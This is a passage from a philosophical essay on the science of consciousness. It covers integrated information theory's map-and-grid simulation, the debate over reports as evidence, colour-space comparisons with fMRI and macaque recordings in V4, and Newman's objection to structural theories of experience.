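Space seems to be the better case for first-hand evidence, but IIT's proponents have built a substitution for it. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021) simulated two simple visual systems that turn an eye towards a bright dot. Each has seven receptors, a middle layer of seven units and four units that control the eye muscles. The grid system has weak lateral connections between neighbouring units in the middle layer, which the map system lacks.

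Both systems usually fixated the dot within 50 time steps. When a dot wandered across the eye's field of view, the probabilities of each muscle response to each input were almost the same in the two systems (correlation 0.97). An observer could read the dot's position off the middle layer equally well in both. But according to IIT, the grid is a single entity with 79 distinctions, while the map is seven separate units with one distinction each. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the map can't have any experience of space.

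They don't regard this as a problem for IIT. An observer outside the map can tell that unit A responds to a position next to B's, but nothing inside the map relates A to B. Haun and Tononi make a similar point about a digital camera's sensor, from which one can also decode positions. If the feeling of extension has to come from relations inside the system, an orderly arrangement of independent units isn't enough to produce it.

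Grasso and colleagues then describe a stranger case, in which a surgeon scrambles the connections from the receptors to the grid and rearranges those from the grid to the muscles to compensate. The eye would follow a moving dot almost exactly as before. According to IIT, however, the dot would now seem to appear at one random location after another instead of gliding across the visual field.

The case extends to a person if the surgeon also corrects every other pathway leading out of the grid, including those that control speech. The person would then say that the dot moves smoothly from right to left. Since her reports would stay the same while IIT's prediction changed, this is a substitution. If the brain areas that form her beliefs also receive the corrected signals, then even privately she would believe that the dot moves smoothly, while she experienced it jumping about.

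### Whether first-hand evidence can do without reports

Usher and colleagues hold that researchers may use first-person evidence, such as what they would see in a volunteer's place, without first converting it into public data. They treat a person's report as good evidence only if she resembles us, the experimenter has no reason to suspect that she is lying, and the mechanisms that connect her experience to her speech or movements work reliably. They also suggest that researchers can be their own subjects when they disrupt recurrent processing with magnetic stimulation.

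Herzog and colleagues answer that pure first-person experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They add that it can't serve as ground truth, because scientists have to support theories with data and can't declare something true independently of data. According to Usher and colleagues, this position allows researchers to use their own observations once they have turned them into introspective reports.

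So far the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Usher and colleagues explain why a button press carries any information about experience, while Herzog and colleagues explain what evidence a researcher has to produce when others disagree. A neuroscientist who stimulates her own brain may not need a report to learn that her experience has changed, but her colleagues do. One can accept both that first-hand acquaintance gives reports their meaning and that theories must be tested against those reports.

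Usher and colleagues and Haun and Tononi disagree more directly about how far introspection can be trusted. People make mistakes about their own experiences, but Usher and colleagues reply that their method relies on awareness itself, not on accurate beliefs about what one is aware of. That may establish that there is something for a theory to explain, but it isn't enough for Haun and Tononi, who need to know that the area shared by two overlapping spots is always a spot. This is a belief about what experience contains, and awareness alone doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

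The scrambled grid is relevant to the requirement that reports depend reliably on experience. The patient's description follows the corrected signals, so it would be the same whether the dot seemed to glide or to jump. If she tried to check IIT's account of space by introspection, she would report that her experience confirmed it. Herzog and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts IIT has no grounds to trust the reports behind its axioms, and the patient is a concrete example of this problem.

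A proponent of IIT can reply that experience is identical to a structure of physical causes, so it can't be a by-product with no effects. But the patient's words depend on which neurons fire and where their signals go, while the locations she experiences depend on the lateral connections, and the surgeon has made her words and her experience disagree. The proponent can add that ordinary brains aren't scrambled, and that in them description and experience agree. This may well be true, and Usher and colleagues would accept it as a starting point. But it doesn't follow from IIT, and we can't use people's descriptions to confirm it without already assuming it.

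### Deriving a theory from experience

Kleiner and Hoel hold that a theory can escape testing only if it follows uniquely from the nature of experience. Such a theory would not need this kind of support. For IIT to meet this condition, we would have to be able to settle its axioms by introspection, and the axioms would have to allow only one translation into physical terms.

Kleiner and Hoel say that the facts of experience do not fully determine IIT's physical requirements. The theory's history supports them. Hendren and colleagues recount that the 2014 version compared causal structures using the earth mover's distance, and that the 2023 version replaced this with another measure for calculating integrated information. Human experience did not change between the two versions. The later measure may translate the axioms better, but that would not make it the only possible translation.

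The other obstacle is that we don't know what nonhuman experience is like. A property that seems essential because humans can't conceive of an experience without it might be essential only to human experience. This doubt applies to the claim that every conceivable experience of space has the same four relations, since the people doing the conceiving have human visual systems. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that a theory built on phenomenology can confidently identify only human-like experiences, and can't identify even those uniquely.

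This argument refutes the view that IIT needs no further tests if it fits experience well. It doesn't count against Haun and Tononi's account as a hypothesis, because they accept that it needs testing and propose experiments.

### Testing theories on humans first

Usher and colleagues would restrict those tests to humans for now. They argue that researchers should be bold about the kinds of evidence they use but modest about the systems they apply it to. Under their "humility principle", researchers should not extend results from humans to systems that differ substantially from us, such as a robot with a feedforward network for a brain. The principle constrains functionalists too, since sharing our functional organisation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a robot to be conscious. Usher and colleagues also allow a more ambitious approach, in which researchers extend a theory to other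 systems by analogy or inference to the best explanation.

The humility principle protects a theory narrower than IIT. IIT identifies experience with Φ-structures wherever they occur, and Hendren and colleagues want to use the theory to draw conclusions about unresponsive patients, animals and artificial systems. A proponent who dismisses the feedforward robot as a case current science can't assess can't also use IIT to conclude that the robot is unconscious.

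Kleiner and Hoel object that such a restriction makes the behaviour of other animals irrelevant. Usher and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they would include animals that are neurologically similar to humans. They would probably still exclude octopuses and their relatives, although these animals are intelligent and consciousness researchers study them.

The restriction also doesn't rule out the substitutions within human brains that Kleiner and Hoel conjectured, and Haun and Tononi's account suggests one. They predict that the experience of space would cease if the lateral connections in the relevant visual areas stopped working, even if the neurons still worked and signals still passed through. In the simulation by Grasso and colleagues, leaving out those connections hardly affected the eye movements. If losing them affected a volunteer's speech as little, she would still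 say that the wall looked extended, while IIT would predict that she no longer experienced space.

Usher and colleagues discuss an objection of this kind, in which someone replaces recurrent circuits with equivalent feedforward ones. They answer that the resulting robot matters only to a general theory of consciousness, not to a theory of human consciousness. But the volunteer is human. They could say that she no longer resembles us in the relevant way, but they could say the same about anyone whose recurrent processing has been disrupted by a magnetic pulse. Yet they propose using those people's reports to test whether recurrence is necessary. By that standard, if the volunteer said that the wall looked as extended as ever, her report would count against IIT.

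## Comparing the structure of experience with brain recordings

A volunteer's ratings describe how her experiences relate to one another, but not what in her brain produces those relations. To find out, researchers record her brain activity and look for the same pattern of relations there. *Linking the Structure of Neuronal Mechanisms to the Structure of Qualia* describes the eventual aim as a general mathematical rule connecting the two structures, as E = mc² connects mass and energy.

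### From brain activity to a table of distances

The experimenter shows the volunteer a series of colours and records the brain's response to each. Electrodes can pick up the firing of single neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers much more of the brain, but instead of firing it tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. With either method, each colour yields a list of numbers, one for every recorded neuron or voxel.

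In an invented example, three neurons in area A fire 40, 12 and 5 times a second when the volunteer sees red, and 35, 15 and 7 when she sees orange. The differences add up to 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, which is a simple measure of the distance between the two patterns. The experimenter repeats this for every pair of colours, in area A and in another area, B.

| Pair | Rating | Distance in area A | Distance in area B |
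|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Orange–yellow | 3 | 14 | 25 |
| Red–yellow | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| Yellow–blue | 5 | 27 | 28 |
| Red–blue | 6 | 29 | 24 |
| Orange–blue | 7 | 34 | 31 |

The ratings correlate at 0.99 with the distances in area A and at about zero with those in area B. Area B still responds differently to all four colours, so a computer program could identify the colour the volunteer was looking at from its activity. An area can therefore carry plenty of colour information without reflecting how similar the colours look.

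The experimenter can also check whether the neural distances merely follow physical differences between the stimuli. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods, describes an fMRI experiment with unfamiliar shapes. Activity in the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects, matched the shapes' perceived similarity more closely than their pixel-by-pixel similarity.

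In Kleiner and Hoel's terms, the ratings are the inference data and the neural distances are the prediction data. A theory would pass this test if it equated the felt difference between two colours with the distance between their patterns in area A. The recordings give the theory a definite basis for its predictions, but the experimenter still learns about the experience from the ratings. Activity patterns also leave out much of what causal-structure theories treat as relevant to consciousness. For example, the final activity of the recurrent network and of its unfolded counterpart would yield identical tables.

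### The structural constraint

Neuroscientists define the neural correlate of an experience as the minimal brain activity that is sufficient for it. A strong correlation isn't enough to identify this activity, because processes that lead up to the experience or follow from it can accompany it just as reliably. In 2021 the philosophers Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre proposed using structure to distinguish the correlate from these processes. Under their structural similarity constraint, a neural system can be the proper correlate of a family of experiences only if its states are related to one another as the experiences are. If orange looks more like red than like blue, the neural state for orange must be closer in some respect to the state for red than to the state for blue.

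If its relations to other colours make the experience of a shade of red what it is, as the proposal claims, no isolated brain state can be sufficient for that experience. Researchers first have to find the system that underlies the whole colour space, then ask which of its states corresponds to that shade. They should also map each participant's own colour space before scanning. Fink, Kob and Lyre expect someone with red–green colour blindness to experience every colour differently, because changing some of the relations changes every colour's position in the space.

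The constraint allows several neural states to correspond to one experience, since people can lose neurons and still see colours as they did before. It also allows a brain area to have a lot of structure that has no counterpart in experience, such as the relative masses of its neurons.

Comparing the structure of experience with brain recordings works best for ranking candidate brain areas, because no area will match a measured colour space perfectly and different psychophysical methods produce slightly different spaces. The comparison also provides little evidence when the experiences are very simple. If people could only tell hunger from fullness, almost any area with two distinguishable states would match.

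### Eight colours in the scanner

Fink, Kob and Lyre illustrate the constraint with an fMRI experiment from Brouwer and Heeger's *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009). Five people with normal colour vision each had three to five scanning sessions. They saw coloured rings drift inwards or outwards for a second and a half at a time. Each time, the rings had one of eight hues, which were equal in lightness and evenly spaced around a circle in the colour space CIELAB.

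Brouwer and Heeger trained a program to identify the colour from the pattern of activity in each visual area. They also reduced each pattern to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the voxels' responses vary together. They could then plot the colours as points on a plane and check whether neighbouring points belonged to neighbouring hues.

| Area | Colours identified correctly (chance: 12.5%) | Did similar colours produce similar patterns? |
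|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 93% | Not consistently |
| V4, a later area | 73% | Yes, in a nearly circular ring |
| VO1, next to V4 | 48% | Yes, with one colour out of place |
| MT+, which responds to motion | 32% | No |

These figures combine data from all five people. The contrast between V1 and V4 was weaker in individuals but still statistically significant.

A second analysis showed why the order of the colours matters. Brouwer and Heeger left one colour out when they fitted a model of colour tuning to the responses, then tested whether the model could identify that colour. Accuracy fell from 81 to 45 per cent for V1 but hardly changed for V4. The model could interpolate in V4 because the response pattern for an intermediate hue lay between those for its neighbours, whereas in V1 the pattern for orange was not halfway between those for red and yellow.

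Fink, Kob and Lyre conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate for the neural correlate of colour experience and that V1 is probably just a statistical correlate. The match in V4 is unlikely to be a coincidence, since eight colours can go around a circle in 2,520 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. But the test mostly compared the order of the colours, so it gives little evidence about the distances between them. The case against V1 also depends on giving priority to the largest sources of variation. Some other pairs of components in V1 put the colours in roughly the right order, but they accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation, compared with about 11 per cent for the first pair.

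The participants watched a stream of letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button when a white K was followed by a black one. They didn't rate any colours, so their brain activity has the advantage of being free of any effects of judging colours. But Brouwer and Heeger compared this activity to the structure of CIELAB, which is based on other people's judgments of colour. The evidence therefore still includes reports, made outside the scanner.

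Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, collected judgments during brain scanning. They used eight hues chosen separately for each of ten participants, including the red, yellow, green and blue that looked purest to that person. In different blocks, participants rated how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness they saw. In and around V4, more similar hues produced more similar activity patterns, whichever question participants were answering. In some frontal and parietal areas, the patterns depended on the question as well as the hue.

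This suggests that the structure in V4 doesn't come from preparing a particular answer. But the task does affect V4, whose patterns shift towards colour categories when people name colours instead of attending to something else. Researchers would need similarity judgments from both conditions to find out whether the task also changes how the colours look.

### When the stimulus has the same structure

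A match between brain responses and colour space is less informative if earlier stages of vision have it too. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Bohon, Hermann and colleagues, 2016) analysed recordings from single neurons in and around V4 in two macaques. The recordings included responses to 45 hues, each at three brightness levels, from 300 cells in colour-selective patches called globs and 181 cells between the globs. Distances between the response patterns correlated with distances in a standard human colour space for both groups of cells, and more strongly for the globs.

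They also simulated cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The colours again came out in the right order, although with distorted spacing. This is not very surprising, because LGN cells compare signals from different types of cone in the eye, and two such comparisons are enough to place hues around a ring. But when Brouwer and Heeger simulated comparable signals in a different way, similar colours did not end up next to each other. Whether an early stage of visual processing seems to mirror colour experience may therefore depend on how researchers model it.

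The LGN is an unlikely place for colour experience to arise, so the order of the hues is weak evidence that an area underlies colour experience. The exact spacing of the hues is better evidence but harder to measure, and Bohon and colleagues acknowledge that no standard colour space is perfectly uniform. V4 also probably inherits some of its structure from earlier stages of visual processing. According to *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color*, V4 responds more strongly to red than to green and to blue than to yellow, and these biases correlate with biases in the LGN and V1.

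*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* compared people's judgments of how similar objects are with magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The two became correlated 80 to 100 milliseconds after an object came into view and stayed correlated for at least half a second. The earliest part of the correlation could reflect the first sweep of signals, which recurrent processing theory takes to be unconscious. The later part could reflect conscious processing, but similarity alone doesn't show when processing becomes conscious.

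Rivalry experiments can separate the stimulus from the experience. When the rival stimuli are colours, activity in V4 and VO1 corresponds to the colour people currently see, whereas activity in V1 and V2 corresponds to the light. This is more direct evidence for V4's role in colour experience than the ring of hues is, though it ordinarily still depends on people's reports of which colour they see. Later areas can also carry detailed information about suppressed stimuli. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a region that represents faces. Researchers could decode both the face the animal saw and the one it did not, and the two occupied different dimensions of the neural activity.

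### Why the structure has to affect the ratings

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that matching structures is the wrong place to stop. Doerig was also an author of the unfolding argument, and the new argument again starts from the fact that researchers only have access to experience through reports. It has three premises:

1. The structure of experience corresponds to a structure in the brain.
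2. Under normal conditions, the structure that researchers obtain from similarity ratings corresponds systematically to the structure of experience.
3. The first correspondence can explain the second only if the neural structure affects behaviour in a way that preserves its relations.

They conclude that the claim that the neural structure mirrors experience can be tested empirically only if that structure shapes people's reports. Otherwise the structure and the experience could change together while the ratings stayed the same, and the ratings would no longer be a guide to either.

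Anyone who looks for experience in brain structure accepts the first premise. The second has exceptions, such as participants who feel pressure to give a certain answer, but without it similarity ratings would be useless as evidence. The third is more open to doubt. Suppose V1 sends signals both to V4, which determines the experience, and to a separate area that produces the ratings. If both receive the order of the colours from V1, the ratings will match the experience even though V4 has no effect on the ratings, so they would still be informative in ordinary circumstances.

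Paßler and Doerig could reply that nobody could confirm this arrangement. Damaging V4 would change the experience without changing the ratings, so the result would look the same as if V4 had nothing to do with experience. This reply supports a weaker version of the third premise, that researchers can test whether a structure matters only if it affects the ratings. The weaker version is enough for their main point about method.

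They use this requirement to rule out several kinds of neural structure, including the physical arrangement of neurons. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex often respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but if a surgeon could move a neuron and keep all its connections intact, nothing downstream would change. The neurons' positions therefore can't be what makes two points look close together.

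They also rule out causal structure of the kind that IIT identifies with experience. Adding a loop that affects nothing downstream, or disabling neurons that are already silent, changes the causal structure without changing any report. These cases count against IIT's claim that the whole structure matters to experience. They leave open that connections sometimes affect reports in an orderly way, as the training experiment by Song, Haun and Tononi suggests.

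Activity patterns remain the best candidates, but only if later processes use the relations among them. Paßler and Doerig illustrate this with a "winner-takes-all" mechanism, which passes on only the strongest signal. V4's pattern for orange might closely resemble its pattern for red, but if the next stage receives only a signal meaning "orange", the resemblance is lost. Researchers have proposed such a mechanism for colour. People with this mechanism could still rate some colours as more alike than others, because a later stage could have a stored list of similarities, like the third machine in the four-colour example. Their ratings would then match the distances between V4's patterns, even though those distances did not produce the ratings.

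Even a structure that the brain does use may fit more than one kind of experience. Colour signals vary along two dimensions, red–green and blue–yellow, and emotions can be arranged along two as well, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. A plot of activity in either system might show the same two-dimensional space. Paßler and Doerig argue that a system's connections to the rest of the brain determine whether its activity represents colours or emotions, so no local pattern can determine the content of an experience by itself.

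### Changing the pattern and asking again

An intervention could show whether the distances in V4 contribute to the ratings. Suppose an experimenter could gradually shift a volunteer's V4 response to orange towards her response to yellow, without changing her responses to the other colours. If the ratings depend on distances between these responses, her ratings for orange should gradually approach those for yellow. Orange's rated difference from red should rise from 2 to 4, while its difference from yellow should fall from 3 to 0 and its difference from blue from 7 to 5. The three ratings that don't involve orange should stay the same.

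If the ratings instead come from a winner-takes-all mechanism with a stored list, small changes in the pattern should have no effect, because "orange" is still the strongest signal. Once the signal for yellow becomes stronger than the one for orange, all three ratings should jump to their new values at once. If V4 doesn't contribute to the ratings, they shouldn't change at all.

Nobody can yet adjust activity this precisely in a healthy person. Fleming and Shea note that methods for inactivating and stimulating neurons are easiest to use in animals, and suggest combining them with behavioural tests of similarity. In people, researchers could use magnetic stimulation, or study patients with brain damage, to see whether disrupting the prefrontal cortex alters similarity judgments.

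As with weakened connections, a clear success might reflect a change in how the volunteer uses the scale rather than in how orange looks. Altering the eye's response to orange would also shift the ratings in the same orderly way. An effect on ratings therefore rules out areas whose activity only correlates with the ratings, but not earlier stages of vision. Adding the structural constraint leaves fewer candidates, since the eye's signals should fit the spacing of the ratings less well than V4's do.

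Together, these tests could go beyond correlation and identify a candidate mechanism, in which certain patterns of brain activity lead a person to judge orange as closer to red than to blue. Such a mechanism would still not amount to lenient dependence if the systems under study included a list or a simulation that gave the same judgments.

### Which theories have room for a quality space

Fleming and Shea ask whether the similarities among experiences can help decide between theories of consciousness. Their answer depends on which similarities a person experiences. On a modest view, she experiences only the relations among things she is currently aware of. If she sees a red patch and an orange patch together, she experiences their similarity, but seeing only a red field involves no comparison with blue. Fleming and Shea compare this with a thermometer, which shows one temperature at a time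 even though its readings form an ordered scale.

On the more ambitious "whole-structure" view, the way red looks to a person depends on the entire colour space, including colours she is not currently seeing. If she lost the capacity to see blue, red would look different to her. Similarly, the location dot on a phone's map represents its relation to every other place shown. The view also implies that a creature that could only ever experience a single flash would not experience it as any particular colour.

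The theories they discuss can all accommodate the modest view, but they differ on the whole-structure view:

- Localist theories hold that activity within the sensory areas is enough for experience. The whole structure is already there, so it can affect how each colour looks.
- Full-content theories require another part of the brain to represent the sensory information again. Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory and Rosenthal's theory of higher-order thoughts are examples. To accommodate the whole-structure view, the second representation would have to reproduce the entire space whenever someone sees a single colour.
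- Lean theories require a further process but no second copy. In the higher-order state space model, which Fleming proposed, a higher-level signal marks sensory content as reliable enough to become conscious. The content stays in the sensory areas, along with its structure.

Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory falls between the last two. In this theory, the brain keeps an index of sensory states, and similarities between the index entries determine how experiences compare. Fleming and Shea think the theory would be hard to reconcile with the whole-structure view because the index would have to reproduce all of those similarities.

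Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where full-content theories usually locate the second representation, are hard to interpret. Researchers can decode what a person or monkey is seeing from this region, even when nobody asks for a report. But its response to a stimulus is brief, while the relations among patterns in sensory areas stay stable as long as the stimulus is visible. The prefrontal code also makes differences in a feature larger or smaller depending on whether the feature matters for the task. This could mean that the code has little to do with how things look, or that how things look changes with the task. Similarity judgments sometimes change in this way, so Fleming and Shea leave the question open.

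Their argument against full-content theories therefore depends on the whole-structure view being true, and there is little evidence for that view. They cite the experiment by Song, Haun and Tononi as support, but the training may also have altered the activity that the test points produced. People might then have judged the distances differently because that activity had changed, even if the rest of the space does not matter in its own right.

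### Silent units and the missing test

*Beyond accommodation* defends IIT in reply to Fleming and Shea. It welcomes their interest in structure but argues that IIT had already predicted much of what they now fit into functionalist theories, including a role for lateral connections. A successful prediction deserves more credit than an explanation after the fact, because a flexible theory can accommodate almost any result. But predicting an effect doesn't prove the theory, and a functionalist can also expect altered connections to change people's judgments.

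The other concern in the commentary is whether functionalists can consistently accept that silent neurons contribute to experience. When the volunteer looks at a red field, neurons that respond only to blue may not fire at all. On the whole-structure view, they could still affect how red looks. Proponents of IIT have long held something similar, because they count a silent neuron that could have fired as part of the system's causal structure. Functionalists, however, tie experience to what a system does, and these neurons seem to be doing nothing.

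One functionalist answer is that a system's function includes what it would do in other circumstances. A mark on a thermometer means 20 degrees partly because the mercury would be at a different mark if the room were colder. This makes the whole-structure view coherent, but the view still has to be tested. Fleming and Shea propose altering the space of possible patterns and then artificially recreating one of the original patterns. If the whole space matters, the person's experience should differ even though the pattern is the same.

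In the colour example, the experimenter would disable the neurons for blue and recreate the activity that the red field used to produce. This has the same problem as disabling silent neurons during a rating task. If only the recreated activity affects what the volunteer says, she will describe the red the same way whether or not it looks different to her. Her description could change only if the disabled neurons also affected her speech in some other way, and then the experimenter would have to show that the red looked different to her, not just that she described it differently.

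## What a match between two structures can establish

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and find a brain area whose response patterns are related to one another exactly as a volunteer's colour experiences are. The less freely they could choose the physical relations, the more strongly the match would support the claim that the area underlies her experience of colour, because with complete freedom they were certain to find a match.

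### Four experiences and four objects

The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. On Russell's view, we know that some relation holds among physical things in a certain pattern, but not what the relation is. Newman objected that this is almost no knowledge, since for any collection with enough members, some relation holds among them in that pattern.

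The table of four colours shows why. In that table, red looks most like orange, orange looks most like red, yellow looks most like orange, and blue looks most like yellow. In mathematics a relation is simply a set of ordered pairs, so "looks most like" is the set

{(red, orange), (orange, red), (yellow, orange), (blue, yellow)}.

Now take a coin, a button, a pea and a bead. Pair red with the coin, orange with the button, yellow with the pea and blue with the bead, and define a relation *R* among the objects as the set

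{(coin, button), (button, coin), (pea, button), (bead, pea)}.

Two colours stand in the first relation exactly when their partners stand in *R*, so the pairing is an isomorphism. The numbers in the table can be matched too, by assigning 2 to the coin and the button, 7 to the button and the bead, and so on. Any of the 24 ways to pair the colours with the objects would have worked, and so would any other table of ratings. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, cites the general theorem that if a collection has as many members as a structure has elements, there is an isomorphic structure on that collection. For example, a set of 93 grains of sand can have the same structure as a set of 93 colours.

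A theory consisting only of the claim that some physical structure mirrors experience is true of anything with enough parts, whether a brain or a bucket of sand. Beyond the description of the experience, it specifies only a minimum number of physical parts.

Fixing the relation in advance gives the theory content. Suppose the theory is that the difference between two colours equals the distance in centimetres between the objects paired with them. No arrangement of the four objects satisfies this. If the coin, button and pea are the right distances from one another, and the bead is 7 cm from the button and 6 cm from the coin, then the bead must be at least about 5.7 cm from the pea, but the table requires 5 cm.

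### Relations in space and time

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman that April. He explained that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between perceptions and the rest of the world, so he had not really meant that we know only structure. Lyre (2022) avoids the objection in the same way in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*.

Lyre asks how brain states can refer to things outside the brain. A nerve impulse doesn't indicate whether light, pressure or a chemical set it off, so the brain seems to receive only a pattern. But if something touches a person's arm in two places, one after the other, two nerve fibres fire in the same order. Lyre concludes that relations in space and time can pass from the world into the brain and remain spatial and temporal. Overlap between the senses then connects other qualities to these relations. For example, a black surface in the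 sun looks dark and feels hot.

This may explain how brains represent the world, but it doesn't identify the physical relation that corresponds to similarity between colours. Lyre himself holds that the brain's colour maps mirror an abstract order of features, not anything laid out in space or time.

Restricting the physical relations to spatial ones would not help much if researchers could choose the elements freely. Colour experience varies in roughly three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness), so researchers could imagine a tiny three-dimensional model of colour space inside the brain's grey matter and pick the neuron nearest to each of its 93 points. The distances between those neurons would approximate the differences between the colours, even if the neurons had nothing to do with vision.

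Lyre recognises that structural similarity is easy to find. Someone's neural map might happen to have the same layout as a crater on the moon. In his view, the map represents the crater only if the two have a suitable causal connection and the person's brain can use the similarity. These two conditions exclude more accidental matches than the appeal to space and time does. Paßler and Doerig similarly require later brain processes to use the relations among activity patterns. The relation *R* does not meet this requirement, because listing the coin and the button as a pair has no effect on either.

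Even a match that met all these conditions would not show that a system is conscious. Lyre intends his theory to explain which experience a conscious system has. He leaves what makes a state conscious to another theory, such as global workspace theory or recurrent processing theory.

### Redefining the structure of experience

Kleiner looks for the solution in what it means for experience to have a certain structure. Researchers usually require that the elements be experienced qualities and that the relation among them exist. Since a relation is just a set of pairs, any set of qualities meets the second requirement automatically.

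Among humans this causes little trouble, because an experimenter can point to two chips and say that the relation in question is how alike they look. A theory that also covers animals and machines can't rely on shared language and has to specify the relation by mathematics alone. Kleiner's example is IIT, whose algorithm produces a Φ-structure for any system but doesn't translate that structure into experiential terms. David Chalmers calls this gap the Rosetta Stone problem. If meeting the usual two requirements is enough to have a structure, then saying that a bat's experience has a particular Φ-structure specifies only how many elements the experience has.

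Kleiner therefore strengthens the second requirement. He first considers adding that each relation must correspond to something in the experience, but this thing might have nothing to do with the relation. Requiring it to connect the same number of qualities as the relation is not enough either, because very different relations can each connect two qualities. He settles on a criterion that he and Ludwig had proposed for other reasons, which requires something felt to come and go with the relation as experience changes.

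For colours, this excludes arbitrary sets of pairs. The set {(red, blue), (yellow, orange)} exists, but (red, blue) and (yellow, orange) presumably have nothing in common that all other pairs lack. By contrast, a person can notice that a colour is the closest match to a reference colour.

Chalmers endorses a rival solution, which is to count only "natural" relations. Kleiner objects that scientists' views of what is natural change over time. He also denies that experience comes with mathematical relations that could be natural or unnatural, since mathematics is a way of describing experience.

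Kleiner sees one limit to his solution, which characterises relations by the rearrangements of elements that preserve them. If a relation gives every element a unique position, no rearrangement preserves it, so rearrangements can't distinguish it from other relations of this kind. He says that a single relation like this could not satisfy his criterion anyway, although several relations together could give every element a unique position.

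This reply seems too strong. Ranking a few colours by their similarity to red gives each a unique position, and Kleiner and Ludwig accept a similar ordering in their colour-chip example. The changes there affect only two chips and don't rearrange the whole set. If the criterion is about changes to particular pairs, we can use it to distinguish such relations, and the limit matters less than Kleiner supposes.

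The criterion gives meaning to a claim about the structure of a bat's or a machine's experience, but it doesn't provide a way to check it. With people, researchers find out what persists from one experience to the next by asking them.

The criterion also applies only to experience, not to the brain. A theorist could carefully define the structure of colour experience and still say only that some physical structure matches it, which would again be true of the coin, button, pea and bead. Kleiner sketches an extension to physical structures, under which a relation counts only if some property of the world comes and goes with it in all situations that the laws of nature allow. This would exclude *R*, unless any arbitrary grouping of things can count as a property, in which case Newman's problem would return at the level of properties.

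### Grounding relations in what is inside each experience

According to Hendren and colleagues, Newman's objection threatens the view that red is nothing more than its place among other experiences. In IIT, each experience has its own internal structure, and red is similar to orange because their structures are similar. Their similarity depends on those structures, as the similarity of two keys depends on their shapes, so it can't be assigned at will.

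This is a good answer for the physical side of the match, because IIT specifies which relations count. A coin and a button that don't affect each other have no overlapping causes or effects, even if we define a mathematical relation that pairs them.

For the experiential half, the answer is only as good as the description of the experience's internal structure. Haun and Tononi offered such a description for space, but nobody has one for colour. Until someone does, IIT's proponents can say only that redness has some internal structure, which is the kind of claim Newman objected to.

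### Whether experience and brain need to match at all

Researchers who look for a match assume that a structure-preserving mapping exists between experience and the physical world. In his paper on the structural turn, Kleiner argues that they have adopted this assumption without justifying it. Many find it natural because such mappings are common in mathematics.

If the assumption is true, researchers could search the brain for a structure like that of experience without first establishing what the subject consciously saw on each trial. It would also refute every theory that relates brain and experience in some other way. Kleiner counts IIT among these, because the algorithm that turns a description of neurons into a Φ-structure does not preserve the neurons' structure. A defender of IIT could call the Φ-structure itself physical, so that experience matches it perfectly. Kleiner replies that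 this structure appears nowhere else in the physical sciences. The assumption is empty if theorists may define a new physical structure whenever they need one.

He first objects that a structure-preserving mapping presupposes both structures. If only one is given, a theorist can take any pairing and define the other structure so that the pairing preserves it, as with the coin and the button. So the mapping can't explain or predict the structure of experience.

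The second argument is that a mapping pairs individual points but doesn't determine which structure experience has. An explanation should also cover what would have happened under different conditions, and a mapping between two given structures doesn't. Kleiner gives the analogy of a computer game, whose code determines the scene on the screen without resembling it. The brain might determine the structure of experience in a similar way, in which case a search for resemblance would miss the connection.

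The direction of the mapping matters too. Fink, Kob and Lyre map brain states to experiences. Such a mapping has to ignore brain states that have no counterpart in experience, as well as many physical relations. Kleiner points out that such a mapping always exists if it may ignore both. He considers it more meaningful to map every experience to a physical counterpart and require the counterparts to have the same structure as the experiences.

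These arguments are convincing against the general assumption, but they do not rule out specific theories that happen to preserve structure. In the invented recordings, the distances between response patterns in area A ranged from 10 for red and orange to 34 for orange and blue. A theorist could propose that the felt difference between two colours is a fifth of the distance between their patterns. Rounded to whole numbers, this gives all six ratings correctly. It also implies that if an experimenter moved the patterns for red and orange to a distance of 20, the rating would rise from 2 to 4. The general statement that some mapping exists does not imply this, so the prediction comes from the theorist's rule, and the match between the two structures is a consequence of that rule.

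### The price of a definite relation

Newman's argument and Kleiner and Hoel's theorems together suggest a trade-off for structural theories, although none of these authors states it. The trade-off depends on what a theory requires of the physical relation that corresponds to similarity between colours. The table shows in which systems theories with different requirements would find the volunteer's colour structure. In the table, "the list" is the machine that looks up its ratings, and "the unfolded network" is the feedforward copy of the recurrent network.

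| Physical relation required | Coin, button, pea and bead | List | Unfolded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of pairs | yes | yes | yes |
| Any relation that produces the ratings | no | yes | yes |
| Distances between activity patterns | no | no | yes |
| Overlapping causes and effects, as in IIT | no | no | no |

A theory that allows any set of pairs will never conflict with the structure an experimenter infers from the ratings, because the volunteer's colour structure can be found in the list, along with the structure of every other possible table of ratings. Replacing one machine with another doesn't change the prediction, because the theory predicts the same thing for everything with at least four parts.

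The match is no longer empty if the relation must produce the ratings. If an engineer changes the list's entry for red and orange from 2 to 4, the machine's rating changes too, so the entries stand in a real physical relation. They would probably also satisfy Kleiner's extended criterion. But any machine that gives the volunteer's ratings must have something inside it that produces them, so according to the theory, every such machine has her colour structure. This is strict dependence, because the prediction follows from the ratings.

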